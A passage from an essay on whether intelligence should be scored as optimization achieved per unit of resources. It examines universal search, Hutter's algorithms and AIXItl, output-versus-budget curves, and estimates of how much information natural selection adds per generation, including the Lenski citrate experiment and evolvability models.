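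According to Trevisan's *The Program-Enumeration Bottleneck in Average-Case Complexity Theory* (2010), no cleverer schedule can make the slowdown grow only moderately with program length unless P = NP. Most computer scientists doubt that P = NP, which would mean that every problem whose answers are quick to check is also quick to solve.

Universal search is nevertheless far better than blind search when the answer has a pattern. If a 200-bit program can print 10 million identical digits in about 2²⁴ steps, universal search will find them within about 2²²⁴ steps. That is too many to run in practice, but far fewer than the 2⁹⁹⁹⁹⁹⁹⁹ tries that blind search needs. Universal search favours solutions that have short, fast programs, but it treats programs of the same length alike and doesn't use the failure of one to choose the next.

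Experience can reduce the slowdown. Someone who has solved related problems can reuse parts of the solutions, so a useful new program takes fewer bits to specify. In *AI Agents as Universal Task Solvers*, Achille and Soatto (2025) attribute this idea to Ray Solomonoff, a founder of the theory behind these methods. They prove that the logarithm of the greatest possible speed-up equals the information that the past data and the new solution share. Twenty shared bits can thus make a search about a million times faster. In the experiments in *Optimal Ordered Problem Solver*, reusing earlier solutions made universal search 1,000 times faster, which corresponds to about 10 bits.

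*The program is still there* (2026) claims a corresponding limit for finding a short program that generates a given sequence. Each bit of structure built into a search can reduce the remaining search by at most one bit. This limit applies to each problem separately, unlike the no-free-lunch theorems, which concern averages over all problems. The paper's own system infers parts of a program without testing them, and it avoids an exponentially long search only by giving up the ability to find some programs.

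In *How do humans succeed in tasks like proving Fermat's Theorem*, Levin doubts that the constants have to be enormous, though he calls this a feeling. He points out that our brains evolved for "jumping in trees", yet people prove difficult theorems, and he infers that we must have fairly efficient and fairly universal methods of guessing. But it's hard to tell how much of the efficiency comes from a universal method and how much from what mathematicians have learned from each other. Levin also leaves open a precise version of the question, whether any algorithm for the hardest of these search problems is so good that no rival can be ten times faster on infinitely many cases.

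### Hutter's fastest algorithm

Universal search needs a quick way to check answers, and some problems don't have one. *The Fastest and Shortest Algorithm for All Well-Defined Problems* (Hutter, 2002) gives the example of multiplying two large matrices (grids of numbers), where the obvious way to check the product is to calculate it again. Hutter's algorithm searches for proofs that a program is correct instead of checking its answers.

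The algorithm starts with any correct program for the problem, however slow, and does three things at once:

- It spends 10% of its time listing all possible proofs. It looks for proofs that some other program always gives the same answers as the original and finishes within a stated time limit.
- It spends another 10% calculating what those time limits are for the input at hand.
- It spends the remaining 80% running the program with the lowest time limit found so far, in bursts that double in length.

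For any program p that has such a proof, the total time is at most

5 × (p's time limit) + d × (time needed to calculate that limit) + c

The numbers d and c depend on p but not on the input. For large enough inputs, Hutter's algorithm usually takes only about five times as long as the fastest program that can be proved correct, even if nobody has found that program yet. The main term no longer contains Levin's enormous multiplying factor.

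Most of the computation has moved into c, which grows roughly as two to the power of the proof's length. For a proof of 1,000 bits, Hutter's formula gives about 10³⁰⁹ steps, if we take its unspecified constant to be one. A computer performing 10¹⁸ steps a second since the Big Bang would have completed about 4 × 10³⁵. A 1,000-bit proof is only about 125 characters long, hardly enough to state what a realistic program does, let alone prove that it does so.

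Hutter admits that his bounds for c and d are "tremendous". He warns that the standard notation for comparing algorithms can be misleading, because 10⁴² counts as just another constant. If the same kind of problem comes up repeatedly, the algorithm can save its place in the list of proofs and perform the c steps only once, but 10³⁰⁹ steps are too many to perform even once.

### AIXI and AIXItl

*One Decade of Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2012) describes Hutter's most general system, AIXI, a theoretical agent that acts in an unknown environment and receives rewards. AIXI considers every program that could be generating its environment and rejects those that conflict with what it has observed. It then picks the action with the highest expected total reward, averaged over the remaining programs. A program of l bits has a weight of 2⁻ˡ, so simple explanations count for more.

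No computer can run AIXI, because the calculation involves infinitely many programs, some of which never finish. AIXItl is a version that a computer could run in principle. It considers only decision-making programs that are at most l bits long and take at most t steps to choose each action. Each program must also estimate how much reward it will obtain. Before it starts, AIXItl goes through all proofs up to a certain length and keeps only the programs proven never to overestimate their reward. At each step it runs all of these and follows the one with the highest estimate.

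There are about 2ˡ programs of up to l bits, so each action takes on the order of t × 2ˡ steps, as *Towards a Universal Theory of Artificial Intelligence based on Algorithmic Probability* calculates. AIXItl does at least as well as any program within these limits whose estimates have a short enough proof. *A Theory of Universal Artificial Intelligence based on Algorithmic Complexity* applies a related result to chess, concluding that a universal system given time t × 2ˡ can outplay any brute-force program that takes time t. If l is 1,000 bits and t is a microsecond, each move takes about 10²⁹⁵ seconds. The proof requirement would probably exclude a player like AlphaZero, since nobody knows how to prove how well a large neural network will do.

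*Universal Algorithmic Intelligence*, another of Hutter's papers, notes that an ideal agent that knew the map could solve the travelling-salesman problem immediately by comparing every route internally. The paper calls this "unacceptable from a performance perspective".

### Whether the cost is a good reason for a low score

Deep Blue and a table for noughts and crosses score badly on Yudkowsky's definition partly because they are narrow. AIXItl is about as general as a program can be, at least if l is large, so only its use of resources can lower its score. Dividing its optimization power by the resources it uses gives a score of practically zero.

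Definitions that don't count computation give the opposite result. AIXI would score highest on Legg and Hutter's definition, which rewards only success and breadth. Chollet's formula would presumably also rank AIXI and a version of AIXItl with generous limits very highly, because they start with little knowledge and make excellent use of their experience. *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence* predicts that no other learner without extra information could learn a game from fewer rounds than AIXI. Chollet's formula therefore separates AIXItl, which stores almost nothing and finds its answers by exhaustive search, from Block's lookup table, which stores every answer. The quotient gives both a score near zero.

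We can test the quotient's result by imagining that computation is plentiful. On a computer 10⁴⁰⁰ times faster than ours, a version of AIXItl with a much larger l could choose its actions instantly. It could learn an unfamiliar game after a few rounds and adapt when somebody changed the rules. Block's table would still only copy out other people's replies, however much memory was available. Nobody prepared this AIXItl's answers, so it seems much less natural to say that it has only the intelligence of a toaster.

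One could object that the good ideas all come from the programs inside AIXItl. If l is large enough, one of the candidates may simulate a brilliant engineer, and when AIXItl follows her advice, the good idea is hers. AIXItl would then resemble the chess player who copied his moves from grandmasters. But unlike the chess player, who knew in advance who the grandmasters were, AIXItl has to pick the engineer out of 2ˡ programs, most of them useless. It does select well, but only by considering every program.

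I think the amount of computation matters more here than it did for Block's table, provided that we measure it in candidates and not seconds. A faster computer would finish sooner, but AIXItl would still have to consider about 2ˡ programs. The number is so large because AIXItl's method learns nothing about one program from examining another. An efficiency-based definition can reasonably count that against AIXItl as a searcher. It would take a further argument to show that a system that really could consider everything, and always chose well, would not be intelligent.

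Achille and Soatto give a different reason for counting time. A solver with unlimited computation and a way to check answers doesn't need to learn, because it can find every answer by brute force. They call such solvers "savants", and argue that developers who look only at accuracy may build them. To be quick, a solver must learn from the past, and the amount it must learn is at least the logarithm of the speed-up. Speed is therefore good evidence of learning when computation is scarce, but this doesn't show that intelligence is the same thing as speed. They conclude that we should measure intelligent behaviour by its success per unit of time or computation.

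### Why larger budgets lower the score

Any such ratio has a problem even with ordinary blind search. With a budget of 1,000 evaluations, a blind search will find a candidate worth about 10 bits, so its score will be 0.01 bits per evaluation. If the same program runs for a trillion evaluations, it will find a candidate worth about 40 bits, but its score will fall by a factor of roughly 250 million. The ratio therefore rates the program as far less intelligent, even though its method is the same and its result is better.

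This happens because optimization power is a logarithm and the number of evaluations is an ordinary count. When the target becomes twice as rare, optimization power rises by one bit, while the number of evaluations needed doubles. The quotient is therefore higher for searches that stop early. A single random draw averages about 1.4 bits, so a program that guesses once scores higher than the thief who halves the range of combinations with every attempt, which is implausible as a ranking of intelligence.

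An obvious repair is to use logarithms for both quantities and subtract:

surplus = bits achieved − log₂(evaluations used)

Blind search now has a surplus of about zero whatever its budget. The thief who opens the safe in 40 attempts gets 40 − 5.3, or about 35 bits, so the method is about 2³⁵ times faster than blind search. Yudkowsky also takes random selection as his base case in *Economic Definition of Intelligence?*, though he doesn't propose this formula. Levin's measure of how hard a solution is to find similarly combines program length and time. It adds a program's length in bits to the logarithm of its running time, so one extra bit of length adds as much as doubling the running time.

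The surplus is clearly better than the quotient for comparing searches, but it mainly measures how much a system already knows about where to look. A lookup table that retrieves a 40-bit answer in one step gets the full 40 bits, as does a thief who has the combination written down. According to *The program is still there*, no search can save more bits than the structure it contains. Chollet would call this skill and would ask how the system acquired it.

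### Curves of output against resources

One can use Hanson's production function to ask how much a system's output would rise with slightly more of some input. Yudkowsky replied that this also divides output by resources, only in smaller amounts, and wondered whether it was much less naive. He has a point about any single rate. In a blind search, one more evaluation gains about 0.0014 bits after the first 1,000 evaluations and about a billionth of that after a trillion, so this rate also falls as the number of evaluations grows.

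The whole curve of output against resources doesn't have this problem, because a larger budget only moves a system to another point on the same curve. The figures below compare blind search with the halving method on a 40-bit target.

| Evaluations allowed | Blind search: bits | Blind search: bits per evaluation | Halving: bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 3.3 | 0.33 | 10 |
| 40 | 5.3 | 0.13 | 40 |
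| 1,000 | 10 | 0.01 | 40 |
| 1 million | 20 | 2 × 10⁻⁵ | 40 |
| 1 trillion | 40 | 4 × 10⁻¹¹ | 40 |

The halving method does better than blind search at every budget below a trillion evaluations, and its advantage is greatest at 40. At a trillion, the two methods tie because blind search can also finish the task. Comparing methods at equal budgets is therefore informative only if the budget is small enough, or the task hard enough, for the better method to make a difference. The same applies to tests that give AI models a fixed budget.

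Wolpert and Macready recommend a similar comparison for search methods. Each time a method finds a new best candidate, one compares how many evaluations it needed with how many random search would have needed from the same point. Plotting the results over a whole run shows where the search becomes harder and where the method loses its advantage, which a single score would not show.

The shape of the curve matters in the debate about whether AI could rapidly improve itself. In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, Yudkowsky (2013) asks how much a machine would gain by using its mental work to get better at mental work. One argument that it would gain little is that most search spaces are exponentially large, so an amount of work w yields an improvement of only about log(w). A million units of work would then yield an improvement of about 20 units (using base-2 logarithms). Adding those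 20 to the original million and taking the logarithm again raises the result by only about 0.00003, so the process stalls almost immediately.

This would be right if a mind searched for improvements as blindly as the thief with the sound lock. Yudkowsky objects that human ancestors did not need exponentially more evolution for each substantial gain in ability, although he calls his version of the argument "incredibly oversimplified". He also describes a middle position, in which returns are roughly steady and AI gradually speeds up economic growth. He asks supporters of each view to specify a curve and say which historical observations would refute it. A ratio measured at one budget could not decide between these views, because very different curves can pass through the same point.

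Yudkowsky's comparison between a 40-bit mind and an 80-bit mind that used twice as many operations also makes more sense at equal budgets. A commenter on *Economic Definition of Intelligence?* observed that we don't know what either mind would do with the other's resources. The first might reach 80 bits with another trillion operations, or it might be unable to use them. The commenter suggested treating the ability to use more resources as one dimension of intelligence. This seems reasonable, but it means the curves of two systems can cross, in which case neither is better at every budget.

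AIXItl and a human being are probably such a pair. A common estimate is that the brain performs the equivalent of 10¹⁵ operations a second, or about 2⁶² in an hour. With that much computation, AIXItl could not search beyond programs of about 60 bits, or seven or eight characters, so it would achieve practically nothing, while a person could learn a card game. If both had 10⁴⁰⁰ times as much computation, the person would soon run out of ways to use it, and AIXItl might well do better. With any amount of computation we could provide, AIXItl comes last because it fails at the task, which is a more convincing reason for a low score than dividing its performance by the computation it uses.

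## What natural selection achieves and what it spends

Natural selection also tries candidates without understanding them, but unlike AIXItl it has succeeded, producing wings, eyes and brains with the matter and energy available on one planet. This makes it a better test of an efficiency-based definition than an imaginary machine, because its achievements and the resources it used are real, even if nobody has measured them precisely.

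### Yudkowsky's verdict

Yudkowsky accepts that natural selection works across many domains. It acts on any gene that affects how many descendants an organism leaves, whether through chemistry, flight or courtship, and it produced both bees and beavers. He objects that selection can act on a new variant only after the variant has grown into a living organism and succeeded or failed. A human designer can reject most candidates without building any of them, by reasoning about what they have in common.

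In *Natural Selection's Speed Limit and Complexity Bound* (2007), Yudkowsky repeats the biologist Cynthia Kenyon's remark that a graduate student can do things in an hour that evolution couldn't do in a billion years. He adds that, as far as biologists know, evolution has produced a freely rotating wheel only three times. The student succeeds by abstracting over the search space, not by running quadrillions of thought experiments in the hour.

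The comparison between methods is fair, but the comparison between an hour and a billion years is less so. The hour includes only the time the student spends working. It leaves out the years of education, the centuries of research by other people, and the evolution of the student's brain that made the work possible. If we include all of that, the student's total time is longer than the billion years.

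Yudkowsky's ratio of optimization power to resources is zero only for a system that achieves nothing, so evolution must get a small positive score. This contradicts his conclusion that evolution is "the degenerate case of design with intelligence equal to zero". The surplus formula, which subtracts the logarithm of the number of evaluations, gives blind search a score of zero, but natural selection scores much higher because it keeps partial successes, like the thief with the clicking lock. If a trait requires ten changes worth 4 bits each, and each is useful by itself, selection needs only about 160 tries instead of a trillion, a surplus of about 33 bits.

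One could read the zero as the starting point of a scale, like zero degrees Celsius, marking the least design ability with which cumulative improvement can begin. That is a reasonable convention, but not a measurement. Yudkowsky can justifiably say that evolution is far less efficient than human designers, but how much less depends on two quantities that are hard to determine.

### One bit for each halving

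A simple asexual model shows how survival adds information to a population's genes. Suppose a population contains 1,024 strains in equal numbers, and one strain is fitter than the rest. Every organism makes two copies of itself, and half of the copies die. At best, only the other strains die, so the fittest strain doubles its share each generation and makes up the whole population after ten. A randomly picked organism had a 1 in 1,024 chance of belonging to this strain at the start, so selection has added 10 bits of information, one for each time half the copies died. Real populations gain less, because many deaths are accidents and most advantages are small.

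The geneticist Motoo Kimura, in *Natural selection as the process of accumulating genetic information in adaptive evolution* (1961), defined genetic information as the negative logarithm of the probability that it would arise by chance. This is very close to the measure Yudkowsky proposed for all optimizers in 2008. Kimura showed that the rate of gain is proportional to the substitutional load, the fitness a population loses while a better version of a gene replaces an older one. His estimate of the load gives about 0.29 bits per generation. At that rate, he calculated, the ancestors of today's higher animals gained about 10⁸ bits (12.5 megabytes) in the 500 million years since the start of the Cambrian period.

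Robert Worden derived a similar limit in 1995, and Worden (2022), in *A Speed Limit for Evolution*, restates and defends it. If each pair of parents has N offspring on average, the species can gain in the long run at most about

log₂(N ÷ 2) bits per generation

With four offspring per pair the limit is 1 bit, and with 16 it is 3 bits. Worden counts information in the body and behaviour of a species, not in its DNA. A species gains one bit when it goes from half blue-eyed and half brown-eyed to all blue-eyed, or when the spread of its members' weights falls by half. The limit covers all traits together, so a bit used on the immune system is not available for the brain.

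Worden's example of a realistic rate is a new sense organ that needs 40 bits of design and lets its owners leave 20% more offspring. No animal is likely to get all 40 bits by luck, so he assumes ten stages of 4 bits, each adding 2% to fitness. At the start of a stage, about one animal in 16 has the right variant by chance, and with a 2% advantage that variant takes about 130 generations to spread to half the population. The ten stages take about 1,300 generations, or 0.03 bits per generation, without allowing any time for useful variants to appear.

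Worden uses the limit to estimate how much design a brain can contain. Animals with brains have gone through perhaps 100 million generations. If selection added a tenth of a bit to the brain's design in each, the design contains at most 10 million bits, a little over a megabyte. The human brain's rapid growth took about two million years, or roughly 100,000 generations. Worden gives 10,000, which would make each generation 200 years long. At the same rate, selection added about 10,000 bits over those 100,000 generations, a thousandth of the total.

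The human brain may differ from other primate brains mostly in size, and selection may have needed to add very little genetic information to enlarge it. If this is even roughly right, bits of genetic information are a poor measure of what evolution achieved in producing human beings. Scoring selection by the information it added would give it much more credit for the first 500 million years of brains than for the last two million, when language appeared.

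### Sex and the speed limit

The physicist David MacKay got a very different result in 1999. In his model, a genome is a row of G bits, each of which is good or bad, and an organism's fitness is the number of good ones. The population doubles in each generation and the less fit half dies. Each generation, the population gains up to about 1 bit if it reproduces without sex and on the order of √G bits if it reproduces with sex, or about 10,000 bits for a genome of 10⁸ bits.

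In a population with random genomes of a million bits, the average organism has 500,000 good bits, with a standard deviation of about 500. The fitter half has about 400 more good bits than the average. Without sex, repeated selection soon uses up this variation, because all the survivors descend from a few of the best. Sex reshuffles the parents' genes, so some children inherit more good bits than either parent had, and selecting the fitter half again can gain nearly as much.

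A single halving can yield hundreds of bits partly because MacKay counts correct letters, not improbability. A random genome has about one chance in five of being at least as good as the average survivor of the first halving, so by Yudkowsky's formula the 400 good bits represent only about 2 bits of optimization power. Further gains of the same size become much more improbable. If the population kept up this pace for 100 generations, the average genome would have 540,000 good bits, which represent about 4,600 bits of optimization power, or an average of 46 per generation. On this measure, a sexual population gains few bits per generation at first but soon exceeds Worden's limit.

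MacKay assumes that fitness is the sum of a genome's good bits, which Worden calls absurd. A protein's function depends on how it folds, which is not a sum of separate contributions from the letters of its gene. Worden also points out that a chain of chemical reactions in a cell fails if any enzyme in it fails, so fitness is more like a product than a sum.

The point about folding is strong, but the one about products is weaker than it looks. If no term is zero, ranking organisms by a product gives the same order as ranking them by the sum of its terms' logarithms, so a model like MacKay's can apply to products too. Sex is less effective when genes are useful only in combination, because reshuffling breaks up good combinations as well as creating them.

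In *Natural Selection's Speed Limit and Complexity Bound*, Yudkowsky argued that a mammal species' whole gene pool can gain at most 1 bit of information per generation. He also calculated how much information selection could protect from copying errors. An error rate of one in 10⁸ DNA letters per generation seemed to allow about 10⁸ meaningful letters, or 25 megabytes. But his simulation, in which each pair of parents had four children and the fitter half survived, didn't match this calculation. Wei Dai rewrote the program and reported that the amount of protected information grew with the inverse square of the error rate, so halving the error rate would quadruple that amount.

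Yudkowsky had assumed that every harmful mutation eventually leads to one death. Even if that's true, one death can remove many harmful mutations, because organisms that carry more of them are more likely to die. He withdrew his calculation, but he still thought that a rate of about one bit per generation agreed with the observed pace of evolution.

### A more general limit

The most general result comes from Hledík, Barton and Tkačik (2022), in *Accumulation and maintenance of information in evolution*. They define information by comparing the genomes that could evolve with selection against those that could evolve without it. If selection reliably fixes the same n letters whenever evolution runs under the same conditions, it has supplied 2n bits, since each letter is one of four. If it only makes some letters slightly more likely, it has supplied a fraction of a bit for each. They prove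 that

bits gained per generation ≤ k × N × C

N is the population size, and C is the cost of selection, which measures how unequally organisms reproduce. In the halving example, C is 1 bit. k is 1 for asexual reproduction and 2 when selection acts on both parents.

The earlier limits contained C but not N. The limits differ because halving a population of 1,000 determines whether each of 1,000 organisms reproduces, and these outcomes could together carry up to 1,000 bits. In the asexual example, the outcomes all carry the same information, that one strain is better than the rest, so the population gains only one bit. In a sexual population with weak selection at many places in the genome, different outcomes can carry different information. Hledík and colleagues explain that Kimura and Worden found much stricter limits because they left out the role of chance in finite populations, which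 matters most when selection is weak.

One of their simulations shows how information can be spread thinly across a genome. It has 40 organisms with 1,000 genes each, and every gene has a better and a worse version. Selection is so weak that it supplies only 0.088 bits per gene, but this adds up to 88 bits across the genome. Each better version multiplies an organism's fitness by the same small factor, so fitness is a product, as Worden wanted. In further simulations, populations without sex preserved less information with the same amount of selection.

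With a population of 10,000, two selected parents and a C of 0.03, the limit is 600 bits per generation. At that rate, a million generations could produce 6 × 10⁸ bits, a tenth of what the human genome can hold. Hledík and colleagues don't think evolution was this fast, because some selection was probably strong and therefore wasteful, and changing environments would have reversed some of the gains.

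| Source | What it assumes | Bits per generation |
|---|---|---|
| Kimura | better genes replace older ones at a standard rate | about 0.29 |
| Worden | information counts only if it shows in body or behaviour | at most 1, with four offspring per pair |
| MacKay | sex, and good bits that add up | about 1,000, for a genome of a million bits |
| Hledík and colleagues | any pattern of fitness; 10,000 organisms and C = 0.03 | at most 600 |

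Kimura's figure is an estimate of what happened, while Worden's and Hledík and colleagues' are limits on what could happen, but together they show how uncertain evolution's score is. Hledík and colleagues note that for a breeder, or a programmer who imitates evolution on a computer, the population size also counts as a resource used, because each organism is one evaluation. Dividing by 10,000 organisms gives 0.06 bits per evaluation at their limit and about 0.00003 at Kimura's rate. The thief who could halve the range of combinations got one bit per attempt, about 17 times as much as evolution on the first figure and about 35,000 times as much on the second. On either figure, evolution is still far better than blind search for the same number of bits.

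### How much of a genome selection wrote

Looking at a finished genome doesn't resolve the uncertainty. In *How can we measure the information created by natural selection*, Peck and Waxman (2025) argue that the obvious method, counting the letters that selection now protects and allowing two bits for each, is unreliable because selection may protect letters that became established without it. At least 7% of the human genome is protected, so this method gives 49 megabytes, enough to encode about 80 books.

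The evidence comes from the NK model, which the biologist Stuart Kauffman and his colleagues developed in the late 1980s. A population starts with a random genome, and helpful mutations take over one at a time until no single change would help. If the genome has 5 million letters and each affects fitness independently, about three quarters of the letters change before the population reaches this point. It always ends with the best of the 4⁵⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰ possible genomes, which is an achievement of 10 million bits.

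At the other extreme, the effect of every letter depends on all the others. The population then stops improving after about 17 mutations, when roughly one letter in 300,000 has changed. Any further single change would be harmful, so selection protects every letter, and the counting method again gives 10 million bits. But nearly the whole genome is still random. Yudkowsky's formula gives only about 24 bits for a genome that is better than its 15 million one-letter neighbours on such a landscape.

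The same process, working on a genome of the same length, achieves 400,000 times as much in one case as in the other. Its score therefore depends heavily on the landscape, as expected from the no-free-lunch theorems. Real genomes fall somewhere between the extremes, and biologists don't know exactly where.

The computer scientist Scott Aaronson had made a related point in the discussion of Yudkowsky's 2007 essay. In his example, a program grows mostly by random additions, and someone can correct only a limited number of bits. The finished program may contain far more useful bits than were ever corrected, because the corrections build on whatever was already there.

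Peck and Waxman propose a different measure, called reproductive information. It is the amount by which the theory of natural selection shortens the description needed to identify an organism, given the fitness of every possible type of organism in its environment. The description can be shorter because the theory helps one guess which types are likely. This measure avoids crediting selection for random letters of DNA, but it requires knowing the fitness of every possible sequence, and even ten letters have over a million. Peck and Waxman suggest measuring traits such as height or eyeball length instead, since small changes in these usually have small effects and researchers can estimate the values in between.

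### Trillions of bacteria and one new food

The resources evolution uses are easier to count in a laboratory. In 1988 the biologist Richard Lenski started twelve populations of the bacterium *E. coli* from a single ancestor. Every day, researchers transfer 1% of each culture to a fresh flask, where the bacteria multiply a hundredfold, which takes six or seven generations. Each flask contains a little glucose, which the bacteria eat, and a lot of citrate, which *E. coli* normally can't take in when oxygen is present.

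In 2008, Blount, Borland and Lenski reported in *Historical contingency and the evolution of a key innovation* that one of the twelve populations had begun to grow on the citrate after about 31,000 generations. They had frozen samples from earlier generations, so they could restart the population from different points in its history. Cells from about generation 20,000 onwards sometimes evolved the ability again, but earlier cells did not. Some earlier mutation had apparently made the change possible without itself enabling the cells to grow on citrate. The group later found that the decisive mutation copied an existing transporter gene next to a genetic switch that is active when oxygen is present.

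Each flask produces roughly 500 million new cells a day, so the successful population had produced over two trillion cells, and the twelve together about 28 trillion. A molecular biologist who knows which gene to move can make this kind of change in a few attempts. This illustrates the difference between trying variants and abstracting over them, though the biologist already knows how the bacteria did it.

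Counting all 28 trillion cells towards this one ability would be misleading, because the same cells were also trials of every other possible mutation, and all twelve populations became better at growing on glucose. The experiment also favoured citrate use less strongly than it could have. When Van Hofwegen, Hovde and Minnich selected directly for growth on citrate in 2016, bacteria evolved the ability to use it in as few as 12 generations. The number of organisms needed for an evolutionary innovation depends on how strongly the environment favours the steps towards it, so a single experiment can't show how many organisms an achievement generally takes.

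The cells may not even count as resources that natural selection uses up. The commenter on *Economic Definition of Intelligence?* who tied resources to an agent's goals added that efficiency matters only for intermediate goals, not for the ultimate one. If we treat reproduction as natural selection's ultimate goal, making trillions of bacteria fulfils it. The bacteria are wasted only if we treat them as a means to something that interests us, such as a new way of feeding.

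### When evolution would take too long

Natural selection avoids the long running time of blind search only if small improvements lead towards the target. In *The Time Scale of Evolutionary Innovation* (2014), Chatterjee, Pavlogiannis and colleagues proved that on many fitness landscapes, the time needed to find a useful sequence grows exponentially with the sequence's length. This can happen even if many sequences would be useful and each is surrounded by a broad region where selection favours changes towards it.

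The time needed to reach a target grows exponentially with sequence length because most sequences are far from any given target. Nearly all random sequences of 1,000 letters match a target at only about 250 places. If selection begins to help only when a sequence matches at, say, 600 places, the population has to drift there by chance, and mutation is much more likely to spoil a match than to create one. This tendency gets stronger as sequences get longer.

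Chatterjee and colleagues also describe a process that avoids this problem. It keeps producing fresh copies of a sequence that is already close to the target, as cells do when they accidentally duplicate a gene. Most copies drift away and become useless, but new ones keep starting from the same place. If a sequence of 1,000 letters is three specific single-letter changes from the target, about one copy in 4.5 billion will get there in its first three mutations. Bacteria can produce that many copies, whereas a blind search through all sequences of that length would need about 10⁶⁰² tries. With this process, the number of copies needed grows only as a power of the sequence's length.

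This result suggests that much of evolution's success comes from where its searches start. A new gene usually begins as a copy of an old one that does something similar, much as the citrate-eating bacteria reused a transporter they already had. A score for the latest search alone would leave out the resources that earlier selection used to produce its starting point.

### The computation needed to run evolution again

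Two estimates measure the resources evolution used in units that also apply to machines. In *How Hard is Artificial Intelligence?* (2012), Carl Shulman and Nick Bostrom estimated the computation needed to simulate the evolution of nervous systems. They assumed a billion years of evolution, with about 10²⁵ neurons in existence at any time, mostly in insects. By their estimate, a computer would need to perform 10³¹ to 10⁴⁴ operations per second to finish within a year, or roughly 3 × 10³⁸ to 3 × 10⁵¹ operations in total. The range is wide mainly because nobody knows how much detail a simulated neuron would need.

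Ajeya Cotra's 2020 report on forecasting transformative AI from biological anchors gives a central estimate of 10⁴¹ operations for all the computation animals' nervous systems performed over the course of evolution. She assumed that about 10²¹ animals were alive at an average moment, most with nervous systems as simple as a small worm's, and that each performed about 10⁴ operations per second. This gives 10²⁵ operations per second for all animals together, which she multiplied by 10¹⁶ seconds, roughly the time since neurons first appeared.

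Both estimates count the activity of nervous systems and leave out the bodies and environments that a simulation would also have to include. They also count activity that is not part of selection itself. A worm's neurons find food for the worm, which is a use of its brain rather than a step in designing one. This activity belongs in the total for selection only because natural selection can test a brain only through the life of an animal that has it. An engineer who wanted intelligence could test for it directly, and could skip the animals that died of cold or disease before their brains made any difference.

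The estimates also cover all animals, while Kimura's 10⁸ bits describe the lineage leading to one group of them. Dividing his figure by Cotra's gives 10⁻³³ bits per operation, but the operations counted include those of animals outside our ancestral line, such as beetles. There doesn't seem to be a natural way to decide which animals to count. Counting only our ancestors' populations would raise the score enormously, but it would leave out the competitors, predators and prey that influenced the effect of selection.

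### Credit for building human beings

A common objection to Yudkowsky's verdict that evolution is stupid is that it built human beings. He answers that this confuses the maker with the product. Natural selection need not be able to do what people do, any more than Deep Blue's programmers needed to match its chess. He adds that people are efficient at pursuing human goals, which differ from the spread of genes, as the use of contraception shows.

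The answer shows that we can't infer a maker's abilities from its product's, but the maker may still deserve credit. Deep Blue's victory was good evidence of its programmers' great skill at building chess machines. If an AI system designed machines cleverer than itself, most people would regard this as strong evidence of its intelligence. So would Yudkowsky, who once asked a sceptic on a panel whether a program would still not count as intelligent if it repeatedly rewrote itself, invented its own nanotechnology and built a Dyson sphere (a shell of solar collectors around a star). Since achievement counts towards intelligence under his definition, the human brain should count in evolution's favour. Any reason for treating evolution differently from the AI designer must therefore be something other than what it achieved.

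One possible difference between natural selection and the AI designer is the goal. For natural selection, the nearest equivalent to a ranking of outcomes by preference is reproductive success. Human intelligence therefore counts as an achievement of natural selection only to the extent that it helped our ancestors leave descendants, and bacteria and beetles have left many without it. Anyone who credits evolution with the brain because the brain can prove theorems is ranking outcomes by human preferences, which selection was not optimizing. The AI designer, by contrast, set out to build cleverer machines and succeeded.

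Luck may also have played a larger part in our evolution than it appears. Shulman and Bostrom point out that observers will always find that evolution produced intelligence on their own planet, even if it fails on nearly all others. If it succeeds on one planet in a trillion, the expected amount of evolution needed to produce an intelligent species is about a trillion times what our planet's history suggests. As some evidence against such extreme luck, they consider that octopuses and crows became fairly clever on separate branches of the evolutionary tree, and that observers like us could have existed even if those animals hadn't. But no other branch has produced anything like human intelligence, so this evidence doesn't cover the step from their intelligence to ours, whereas an AI designer can find out whether a success was luck by building a second machine.

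Suppose one AI designer produces a cleverer machine after ten prototypes, and another produces the same machine after making 10³⁰ random changes to its own code and keeping whichever versions passed a test. Both deserve credit for the result, but the most important difference between them is how they use failures. The first understands something about how to build such machines, so it can identify which part of a failed prototype was at fault and avoid every other design with the same fault. The second has only a working machine, and whoever devised the test deserves much of the credit for it.

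Natural selection is closer to the second designer. When an organism dies, its genes become slightly rarer, but nothing records why it died, so selection has to eliminate a similar flaw in another species all over again. A computer that simulated all of evolution in an afternoon would reduce billions of years to hours, but the same number of organisms would have to live and die. A low score based on that number is therefore a fairer criticism of natural selection than one based on the years it took, at least if mutations really do arise without regard to whether they help.

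## Evolution whose variation is not blind

When biologists call mutation random, they mean that a change does not become more likely because the organism needs it. Some changes are still much more common than others. If past selection has made useful changes more common, later selection needs fewer organisms for each success, and the case for giving evolution a low intelligence score is weaker. Programmers have gone further by building evolutionary searches in which a language model proposes the changes.

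### How past selection could improve later variation

Watson and Szathmáry argue in *How Can Evolution Learn?* (2016) that evolution can learn in the sense used in learning theory. A learning system makes many small adjustments in response to experience, and these later direct it towards good outcomes. They suggest that the same principles might explain evolvability, the capacity to produce useful variation.

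Watson (2017), in *Intelligent design without a creator?*, illustrates the idea with the length of an animal's legs. If each leg varies independently, growing taller takes several mutations, and an animal with one long leg may be worse off. If a single mutation lengthens all the legs together, every step can be an improvement. Mutations can also change which traits vary together, so earlier selection affects how easily later selection can produce a taller animal. Watson concludes that evolution has "got smarter" over a couple of billion years. When something as complex as an eye can evolve through small improvements, he thinks this may be because earlier evolution produced the building blocks that made it easy.

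Populations retain what worked in the past because selection changes which genes are common. This is uncontroversial, and *Resolving the paradox of evolvability with learning theory* (2016) compares it to learning by memorization alone. The stronger claim is that evolution can also generalize, producing variants that suit environments the population has never encountered.

Kouvaris, Clune and colleagues (2017) tested this claim in a computer model in *How evolution learns to generalise*. Their simulated organism has 16 traits in four groups, which they draw as the antennae, wings and other parts of an insect. Each group has two useful settings, such as a wing or no wing, and 14 useless settings in between. Of the 65,536 possible insects, 16 have a useful setting in every group. They ignore the exact opposite of each insect, which leaves eight.

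Some of the organism's genes determine the embryo's starting pattern. Others set how strongly traits switch each other on or off as the embryo develops. Both kinds mutate, but the second kind changes much more slowly. A mutation survives only if it makes the organism fitter in the current environment. Fitness depends on how closely the adult matches a target insect. The target changes at regular intervals, and the population encounters only three of the eight targets.

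The connections can acquire information that will be useful later, even though nothing in this procedure rewards future success. If a target requires two traits together, a connection that makes one trait switch on the other improves the match immediately. The traits that make up a wing belong together in every target, so selection keeps strengthening the connections between them. Wings and antennae appear together in some targets and separately in others, so selection pushes the connections between them in both directions.

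How well this works depends on how often the target changes:

- When it changed every 2 generations, the population settled on one compromise insect that matched none of the three targets.
- When it changed every 4 million generations, the population learned the first target and could not learn the others.
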